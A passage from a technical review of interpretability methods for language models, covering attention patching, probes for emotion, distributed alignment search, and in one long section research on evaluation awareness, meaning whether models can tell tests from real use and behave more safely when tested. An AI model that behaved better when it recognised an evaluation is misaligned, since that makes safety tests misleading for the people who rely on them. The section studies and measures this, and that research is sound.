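The experiment also shows how attention weights can carry the effect of an earlier representation. Gandikota and colleagues inserted the other run's panel location at the word for the shape, but kept the original queries in the later heads that attend to the image. The model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases, so the inserted location influenced the answer almost entirely by changing where those heads attended. Freezing attention would have removed the effect, even though the model did represent the location.

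Different models may also solve the same problem in different ways. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined vision-language models when the colour of an object in an image conflicted with what the model had learned about that object. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the relevant heads gave 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image when the model relied on the colour in the image. PaliGemma seemed to change its representations instead. These figures only describe attention patterns, and researchers would need to swap the attention weights to find out how much the answer depended on them.

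### Collecting a variable that is already present

Attention may also determine how much of an existing representation reaches the position where the model produces its answer. Mazaheri tested this by giving Qwen3.6-27B a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that matched four languages with symbols. Mazaheri then instructed the model either to give the symbol for the passage's language or, as a control, to say whether the passage contained a question mark, which did not require identifying the language. Everything before the instruction was the same.

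A single probe could read the language near the end of the prompt under both instructions. Even under the control instruction, it was correct 57.5% of the time, versus about 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Information about the language was therefore present whether or not the task required it.

Mazaheri then copied activations from a prompt in another language and used the J-lens to measure how far that language's name rose in the ranking of possible words. Copying the output of the attention block at layer 39 of 64 improved the name's rank about 40-fold when the task required the language, but only about 1.3-fold for the control. On a logarithmic scale, the 40-fold improvement was about 85% of the effect of copying the whole residual stream at that layer. None of the MLPs tested in that part of the network improved the rank. Mazaheri concludes that attention gathers the variable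 at the end of the prompt when the task requires it, and that no gate there reveals a variable already present in usable form.

The passage has identical vectors in both conditions, like the word "banana" in the banana prompts, so any difference in what later heads copy directly from it must come from their attention weights. But the information may not have come directly from the passage. Copying activations at its last twelve tokens had almost no effect, and intermediate positions in the instruction could have passed the language on through their values. Mazaheri didn't swap attention weights and values separately, so the experiment can't show which route the information took.

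Gathering the variable also had surprisingly little influence on the final answer. If the model had applied its own table to the copied language, it would have given a particular wrong symbol. Copying the attention output produced that symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 when Mazaheri copied the whole residual stream at the same layer. It moved the answer's score in the expected direction, but only about a seventh as far as copying the residual stream did. A stronger reading of a concept at the end of a prompt, as with "afraid" at the colon, therefore doesn't measure how much the concept affects the answer.

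### Which tasks depend on weights and which on values

| Study | What differed between the runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Persuasive or neutral sentence | Weights: 89% of the main head's effect |
| Gupta and colleagues | Version of the model | Weights 61–73% of the difference in susceptibility, values 21–38% |
| Wang and colleagues | Examples processed together or separately, ambiguous tasks | Weights active in 146 of 180 settings, values in 56 |
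| Jiang and colleagues | Supportive or conflicting text | Weights 9–15%, values 65–83% |
| Li and colleagues, three orders | Number of Bs and Cs | Weights 0.12–0.35, values 0.85–0.92 |
| Li and colleagues, all Cs first | Number of Bs and Cs | Weights 0.72, values 0.61 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Image and question | Weights or values, depending on the stage |

Weights dominated in three of these studies and values in one. In the other two, the result depended on the order of the symbols or the stage of the answer. The six studies are too few, and their measures too varied, to estimate how often each dominates in language models generally.

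Weights accounted for most of the difference between runs when the model had to choose among answer options or examples that were the same in both, while values usually accounted for most of it when the material itself had changed, as with the recipes and the symbols. This is partly due to the arithmetic, because swapping attended vectors that are identical in both runs cannot recover any of the difference, and the more of these vectors a researcher changes, the more the values can contribute.

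Comparisons between steered and unsteered runs of the same prompt also give conflicting results. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a steering method for Ouro, a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Steering raised its score on a set of multi-step questions from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the steered attention weights into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers, and copying only the values gave none. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found the opposite when steering whether a model refuses requests. Freezing the attention weights made little difference, while removing the changes to the values greatly weakened the effect.

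For the Tylenol prompts, the pattern suggests that values would account for a substantial share of the effect, because the number is both the text that changes and what later positions have to read. But only one or two tokens change, far fewer than in the studies where values dominated, and heads could also attend more to an unusually large dose. Values and attention may well both matter, as they did with the Cs first.

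## Whether the difference tracks the concept or the wording

Swapping attention weights and values between two runs can show which of them carries a difference, but not what that difference represents. Directions and probes raise the same doubt, since they may track the concept the researcher varied or a word, layout or tone that changed along with it.

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, has repeatedly run into this problem. Safety tests would be misleading if models behaved better whenever they recognised one, so researchers have looked for signs of this recognition in activations. They usually compare questions from benchmarks (standard test sets) with requests from real users. These prompts differ in format as well as purpose. Benchmark questions often come with four lettered options, which people seldom include when they write to a chatbot.

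### Crossing purpose with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and format separately, which gives four kinds of prompt.

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | User requests rewritten as test questions |
| Casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

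Another language model rewrote the requests, with instructions to keep their intent and not to mention evaluation. Devbunova chose casual requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. The probes read the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a standard probe only on benchmark questions and casual requests, as in earlier studies, and a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

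| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Casual requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Let $p$ be the share classified as evaluation, with $E$ for evaluation, $D$ for ordinary use (deployment), $B$ for benchmark format and $C$ for casual. The average effects of purpose and format are then

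$$\text{purpose} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{EB}-p_{DB})+(p_{EC}-p_{DC})\right], \qquad \text{format} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{EB}-p_{EC})+(p_{DB}-p_{DC})\right]$$

For the standard probe, purpose contributes about 2 percentage points and format about 97, while for the second probe, purpose contributes about 96 points and format about 3. The two effects add up to $p_{EB}-p_{DC}$, the difference between benchmark questions and casual requests, so a study with only those two kinds of prompt can measure their sum but not how much each contributes.

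The rigid template seems to be the relevant part of the format. When Devbunova rewrote casual requests in an academic tone but without a template, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

The second probe's success is weaker evidence than the standard probe's failure. The first line of a MuTual dialogue gives little sign of a test, so a probe that classifies every such line as evaluation may have learned the style of MuTual dialogues. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. Devbunova describes the MuTual lines as an approximation and concludes that standard probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, but does not conclude that models lack it.

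Models also rely on format when they judge for themselves whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 open models. The best AUC was 0.622, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts. In benchmark format, it correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts but almost none of the ordinary requests. The wording of the question can also give the model a cue. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 17 questions that mention evaluation directly and adds three that do not, because the word may encourage a model to look for keywords.

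Behaviour can mislead in the same way. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Since compliance fell under both framings, the drop under the grader framing is weak evidence that models behave more safely when they expect a test. Both framings may just make a request sound more serious. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because repeated runs on identical harmless prompts differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

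### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Even when the format stays fixed, a researcher has to choose words to tell the model that it is in a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters. Noël used six framings that presented the task as an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a trial under human oversight, and six that described ordinary use, such as a private chat or an agent partway through a job. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one, put the same task texts in both, and computed a difference of means for each of the 36 pairs. The main experiments used ten small open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

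If these directions represented evaluation itself, rewording the framings should hardly change them. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed from different halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. The similarity between directions from different pairs of framings was only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The gap was almost as large when Noël used only the last token's activations, so it doesn't arise merely because the framings make up many of the averaged tokens.

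About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary one. Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.27. These figures also show why averaging over many framings helps. With six framings on each side, the specific parts shrink to a sixth, and the common share of the average direction becomes

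$$\frac{0.273}{0.273 + 0.399/6 + 0.315/6} \approx 0.70$$

Unrelated directions in spaces this large would have a cosine similarity near zero, so the framings do have something in common. The common part could represent statements about grading rather than the idea of evaluation, because the three ordinary framings that Noël quotes in full all include a statement that nobody is grading the exchange.

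### What happens to claims about model size

Researchers have used such directions to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. They measure how well a direction separates 400 test items into those that resemble testing and those that resemble ordinary use. The score is the largest distance from an AUC of 0.5 in any layer, so 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. The table gives Noël's scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the same evaluation framing but a different ordinary framing.

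| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a live app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one using the last would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation between awareness and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 cases and negative in 15. Earlier studies by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek reported correlations with opposite signs, both within this range.

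With only four models in each correlation, chance alone could produce many of these reversals. To check, Noël recalculated the slopes on separate halves of the test items. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of items. The slope therefore depends on the wording in a repeatable way. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, which included larger models, also showed both positive and negative correlations.

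Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources with generalizability theory, a set of methods for scores that depend on how someone chose to measure. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Different wordings also ranked the models differently. The smallest model had the highest score for 11 of the 36 combinations, and the largest for 14. More test items can't fix this. With $k$ wordings and $n$ sets of items, the reliability of a ranking of models is

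$$\text{reliability} = \left(1 + \frac{w}{k} + \frac{t}{n} + \frac{e}{kn}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $w$ measures how much the differences between models depend on the wording, $t$ measures how much they depend on the test items, and $e$ is the remaining variance, all as multiples of the variance between models. A reliability of 1 would mean that the same ranking always recurs. With one wording and one set of items, the reliability for these four models was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541, which is still below a common standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about ten wordings would be enough to reach that standard for the OLMo-2 models, whose scores differed more.

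In a separate analysis, small technical choices that published descriptions leave out, such as which layers to include and how a file marks the end of a line, accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

Noël's conclusion is about the measurement, not about whether models represent being evaluated. A model could have such a representation even if a direction from one pair of framings measured it badly. The percentages come from a few models and from framings that Noël designed, so they may differ for other models and framings. In the other two families, the reliability for a single wording varied widely but never came close to 0.80.

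### How well a meaningless direction can score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how a direction with no relevant information would score. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this purpose in 2019. A researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference measures how much of the real probe's accuracy comes from the intended property rather than from the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels.

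A difference of means has no training on labels to randomise, so Noël adapted the idea. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two sides of pair $i$, the control direction is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

with each sign chosen at random. About half the pairs now point the wrong way, so the direction no longer represents what distinguishes one side from the other. The prompts, the layers and every other step stay the same.

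These meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values for the four Qwen2.5 models when applied to pairs that Manek had released. Manek's code has two ways of formatting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. Three of the four models beat the control by at least two standard deviations with one of the formats, but none did with both.

The test items explain much of this. The items labelled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use are real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write" and "message" to ordinary use. When two groups of texts differ this much, many directions will separate them to some extent, and taking the best layer raises the score further.

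This weakens one of Nayan and colleagues' arguments for a real representation. They trained a probe on items from the same collection and tested it on reworded versions of other items. Its AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though rewording reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the representation survives changes that disrupt the model's behaviour. But the probe may have used differences in subject or format that also survived the rewording. Comparing the probe with a word-counting classifier on the same reworded items would help show whether it did.

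### A direction from sixteen matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, offer better evidence that a direction can be useful. They started from 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style and length. In one pair, for example, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They computed a difference of means in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and tested it on prompts from different sources, half of them real user requests and half from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

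In each model, the AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, and Heidari and colleagues report that random directions did not explain this. Adding the direction during generation also made models more likely to say they were being tested, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model.

The transfer to MASK would be hard to explain if the direction encoded only the phrase "AI evaluator". However, MASK prompts also differ from user requests in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that their direction is unlikely to depend on these differences, because the original pairs hold them constant. This makes it less likely that the direction encodes style, but it could still separate the new prompts by style by accident, as the meaningless directions did in Noël's control. In some layers, the AUC fell below chance. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron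 model, the last token's activations separated the prompts only in the first few layers, where a response to individual words is more plausible than a high-level feature.

The direction barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and for four of the six models it was no better than for random directions. Models seldom mentioned a test, so there was little variation to predict.

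These results are compatible with Noël's, because a direction built from one set of wordings can affect behaviour and still be a poor basis for ranking models. The case for a common representation would be much stronger if Heidari and colleagues built several directions from differently worded pairs and all of them separated the MASK prompts.

### Emotional texts without emotion words

In studies of emotion, a model may be responding to an emotion word, such as "devastated", rather than to the emotion. Keeman tested for this with 96 short texts that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. One text conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate, a man's photograph and a small urn. Each emotion appeared in three settings, so grief could also follow the end of a career or a relationship. For comparison, Keeman used 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words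 and 96 neutral texts on the same topics as the texts that don't name the emotion.

Probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly in all six Llama and Gemma models, even when the texts contained no emotion words. Distinguishing the eight emotions from one another was slightly harder.

| Model | AUC with emotion words | AUC without emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, two versions | 0.999–1.000 | 0.933–0.954 |
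| Llama-3-8B, two versions | 1.000 | 0.981–0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B, two versions | 1.000 | 0.987–0.989 |

Keeman concludes that models detect emotional significance without keywords but rely partly on them to identify the particular emotion. To test whether the probe was responding to vivid writing rather than emotion, Keeman wrote 24 neutral texts with similar detail and sentence structure. The probe classified none of them as emotional.

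These results are strong evidence that the probes don't detect only emotion words, but they may still be responding to other words. "Urn", for example, is not an emotion word, yet it strongly suggests grief. The probes already separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly in the first third of each network, and in the first tenth of some, so fairly simple cues may be enough. Keeman checked the texts against fixed lists of emotional words. A stricter check would train a word-counting classifier on the texts themselves, as Noël did. The probes could also have learned words specific to one setting, because texts about bereavement could appear in both the training and the test data.

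Transfer between the two sets of texts is more informative. Probes trained on texts with emotion words had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.94 on texts without them, and probes trained on texts without emotion words scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on texts with them. A probe that had learned only "devastated", or only "urn", should have failed on the other set. But in four of the six models, the activations clustered more by set than by emotion. A probe can detect the emotion even when other differences between the texts are larger.

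Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, also removed emotion words from their texts, but left them in another part of the prompt. They wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events and asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to respond to each one six times, with a different emotion each time. They named the emotion in the system message, which gives the model general instructions, using wording such as "Always reply in anger". For each event, they subtracted the average activation across the six versions from the activation for each version, then averaged the results for each emotion across events.

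*Do LLMs “Feel”?* compares six versions of a prompt that describe the same event and differ only in the emotion word in the system message, so the comparison isolates the effect of an instruction that names an emotion. A summary for general readers, published when the study appeared at the 2026 ICML conference, says that any differences in activations can only come from the emotion mechanism, because the texts contain no emotion words. That doesn't follow, since the differences could also come from the word in the system message. In the first layer, a linear probe could already separate the directions this comparison produced perfectly, as one would expect if attention had copied information about that word to the last token.

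The directions influence the tone of a reply. With the instruction removed, adding them produced the intended emotion in replies to 91% of new prompts, and acting on selected neurons and attention heads raised the rate to 99.65%. But a direction that represented "reply angrily" could have the same effect without representing anger in the events the model reads about. Steering was also uneven across models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates to safety training.

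Their data would allow a cleaner test, because each situation has a good, a neutral and a bad outcome described in similar words. Comparing these outcomes with no instruction about emotion would show whether the directions also respond to what happens in the text. Wording may matter even where steering works. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering along directions for pleasantness and intensity also changes how often models refuse requests or flatter the user, and it proposes "lexical mediation" as an explanation, meaning that the effect works through particular words.

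### Edits that change the answer and edits that should not

Another way to separate a concept from its surroundings is to compare two kinds of edit to the same prompt. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, did this with everyday problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." The question is where the painting is now. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the correct answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" does not. They wrote three edits of each kind for every problem, for a total of 2,730 pairs.

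They then patched one attention head at a time. If copying a head's activations from the "South" version changes the output a lot and copying them from the "mountain" version changes it little, the head responds mainly to the relation. If the reverse is true, it responds mainly to the object. With only the "South" version, a head that reacts to any change of word would look the same as one that represents direction.

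The models contained both kinds of head. To see which kind made a model answer as people do, Studdiford and Lupyan disabled the heads that responded most strongly to each kind of edit. In Gemma-4-12B, disabling the heads that responded to objects quickly weakened the correlation between the model's answers and human accuracy. Disabling the heads that responded to relations weakened it less than disabling random heads did. They found the same pattern across 15 models.

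People were sensitive to irrelevant details too. When told that coffee is on the table and someone turns on the stove, 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in such problems.

The conclusion is about human-like answers more than correct ones. Gemma-4-12B chose the correct one of two options only 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. Two stronger models reached 87% and 90% but resembled people less, and the researchers could not examine those models' heads in the same way. A head that responds to the object may also be responding to meaning rather than wording. "Painting" and "mountain" have different meanings, and a head that distinguishes them might represent something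 as abstract as indoors and outdoors. To isolate wording, an edit has to keep both the meaning and the answer the same, for example by replacing "turns around" with "turns to face the other way".

### Controls for the Tylenol prompts

Between 1000 mg and 8000 mg, the danger, the size of the number and its first digit change together. Changing the unit can separate them.

| How the prompt states the dose | Ordinary dose | Dangerous dose |
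|---|---|---|
| Milligrams | 1000 mg | 8000 mg |
| Grams | 1 g | 8 g |
| Tablets of 500 mg | 2 tablets | 16 tablets |

All the doses in a column are the same amount of the drug. If the "afraid" vector follows danger, its activation at the colon before the reply should be higher for 8 g than for 1000 mg, although 8 is a much smaller number. If it follows the size of the number, the order should be reversed. The last row tests whether the digit 8 is responsible, because neither dose in that row contains an 8. The model might not convert the units correctly, so the researcher should first check that its replies treat all three dangerous doses as dangerous.

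A result from a single sentence would still be open to Noël's objection. The researcher should repeat the comparison with many versions of the sentence, for example replacing "I just took" with "I swallowed" or "Tylenol" with "paracetamol", and report the result for each. These edits also show how much the activation changes when only the wording changes. If replacing the brand name changes the "afraid" activation as much as a dangerous dose does, the rise with the dose is weak evidence that the activation tracks danger.

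Meaningless directions can provide a baseline here too. Sofroniew and colleagues built the "afraid" vector from stories on the same topics for every emotion, so a researcher could shuffle the emotion labels within each topic, rebuild the vector and repeat the dose test many times. If scores on the shuffled vectors often rose with the dose as strongly as scores on the real one, the original result would not be evidence that the model represents fear or danger. If they rarely did, but 1000 mg still scored higher than 8 g on the real vector, that vector would contain information the shuffled ones lack, but about the number rather than the dose.

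## Whether changing a representation shows that the model uses it

A direction could pass all these controls and still have no effect on the model's answer. The network might represent danger at the colon and then base its answer on the number alone. To rule this out, researchers change the representation and check whether behaviour changes, as Sofroniew and colleagues did when they steered preferences with emotion vectors. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can affect the output. But the feature account requires that the network also use the direction when nobody intervenes, and an intervention can change behaviour even when that is false.

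### Copying one variable between two runs

In an interchange intervention, the researcher specifies a simple algorithm the network might follow, then tests it with activation patching. For example, to complete "When Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", a model could work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the other name. The repeated name is second here, so the answer is Mary. In a donor sentence that begins "When John and Mary", the repeated name is first. If the researcher copies only the information about this position from the donor run, the model should avoid the first name in the original sentence and wrongly answer "John".

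Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction after such a swap. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

The difficulty is knowing which part of the state to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns it by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in new coordinates, some of which encode the algorithm's variables while the rest hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour. With a single direction $d$ of length one, the patched state is

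$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (d \cdot \Delta)\,d, \qquad \Delta = h_{\text{donor}} - h$$

so the state takes the donor's value along $d$ and keeps its own values in every other direction. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to copy.

In the original experiments, DAS found perfect matches for two variables, whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. The representation of entailment consisted of representations of which words were present, while the representation of equality did not break down similarly. Changing a representation could therefore control the output perfectly without showing whether the network represented a relation or only the words.

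### Dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that a learned direction can also control the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third.

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
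|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the first two units | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch copies the donor's value along a direction halfway between the first and second units. The first unit differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second can affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second. The network then returns 5, which makes it look as if this direction is where the network stores the input, although the network uses the third unit.

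Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. DAS still found a direction in that MLP that had a clear effect when patched. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference in favour of the right name that each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that, on average, the patch reversed the preference.

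| What was copied from the donor | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part with no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus the part ignored by the heads that copy the name | 127.5% | 63.1% |
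| Whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that cannot affect later computation. Copying the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests, and they regard it as a real representation of name position. They also found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist regardless of what the layer has learned.

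They expect this to happen in most MLPs that lie between two components that pass information through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will usually vary with the variable along some direction that doesn't affect its output, and changing them along some other direction will usually shift the output as intended, so DAS only has to combine the two directions.

### Illusion or discovery

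In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations will normally vary in some directions that later computation ignores, because nothing in training prevents it, so a test that penalises a direction for including such variation will also reject good explanations.

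Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as the correct direction. Part of that direction has no effect on the output, because an opposite change in the second unit can cancel a change in the third. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along that vector gives only 1.8, so the correct direction appears to fail the test.

The result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that the original code does rescale, and that this would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling makes it smaller. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from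 bad ones.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can also shrink by half without changing an answer, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually share a signal, so an intervention on one component that halves the logit difference matters even if it flips few answers by itself.

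Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading directions for factual recall, such as one that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce the donor's answer, and they expect many directions to do that. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiments with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

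When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with names, they obtained similar accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They traced most of the position signal to the attention block in layer 8, where accuracy rose from about 11% before the block to 69% after it. No single head in that block scored above zero, which suggests that the heads carry the signal jointly.

The two groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 represents name position but disagree about what a successful patch elsewhere would mean. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", something the network can do even if it doesn't normally do it. That is reasonable to study, but the feature account depends on what the network does with ordinary inputs. The result with random weights is especially hard to interpret as evidence about that.

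### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues' table also shows that copying the residual-stream direction they accept removed more of the logit difference (140.7%) than copying the entire residual stream, which includes that direction (123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this is common. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, which copies everything at the same place. Researchers have usually counted a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have isolated the variable.

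The explanation starts with a gradient. Let $w$ measure how quickly the output changes as the state moves along each coordinate. If the output is close to linear over the range of the patch, copying along $d$ changes it by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The second factor is how far the patch moves the state along $d$, and the first is how strongly the output responds to that movement. For directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ at right angles that together cover the whole space, the effects add up:

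$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

The right-hand side is the effect of copying the whole state. The equation holds because a dot product is the sum of the products of matching components in any set of perpendicular axes. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is negative.

Suppose two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds equally to both coordinates, so $w = (1, 1)$. The table shows two ways to split this change.

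| Direction copied | Movement of the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the direction in which the inputs differ and the direction to which the output responds most. It moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, although the inputs don't differ in that coordinate, and the perpendicular direction moves the state back by the same amount. The direction (1, 0) matches the difference between the inputs exactly but has a smaller effect.

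If the output responded only to the second coordinate, so that $w = (0, 1)$, copying the whole state would do nothing, but copying only the component along the direction halfway between the coordinates would still have an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, an extreme case of the same geometry.

### What the training objective contributes

DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more probable, so overshooting lowers the loss. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions from the same starting points with different losses. They used 90 tasks, including subject-verb agreement, sentiment and facts about cities, and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

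They first patched the vector at the last position after the last layer. Copying the whole vector reproduces the donor run's output exactly, so the correct size of the effect is known. Patching the direction learned with cross-entropy had too large an effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where patching the best single direction clearly did. Each model's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the correct size. When they changed only the objective, so that it penalised any departure from the correct size, the median effect was within 3% of that size.

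Geometry also predicts how large the excess can become. If $\theta$ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction to which the output responds, the best single direction has an effect of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times that of the whole state. At 45 degrees this gives the 1.207 of the example. The median angle in tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3.

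Testing on new examples, the usual protection against overfitting, didn't help, because both the learned direction and its overshoot generalised. On held-out prompts about cities and other entities, the direction still exceeded the correct size in 223 of the 224 cases where that was possible.

Earlier in the network, the correct size of the effect isn't known in advance, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of copying the whole state at each of 18,221 combinations of word and layer in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 combinations, the learned direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.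 Training a direction to match the whole state's effect at the same location again removed most of the excess.

Some published findings hold up better than others in this comparison. A sentiment direction had scored 109.8% at a place where copying everything gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz's rerun gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, so it isn't clear that the direction exceeds 100%. On CausalGym, DAS still outperformed the other methods after Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected an error in the benchmark's code, but most of its lead over whole-state patching came from excess rather than a better choice of location.

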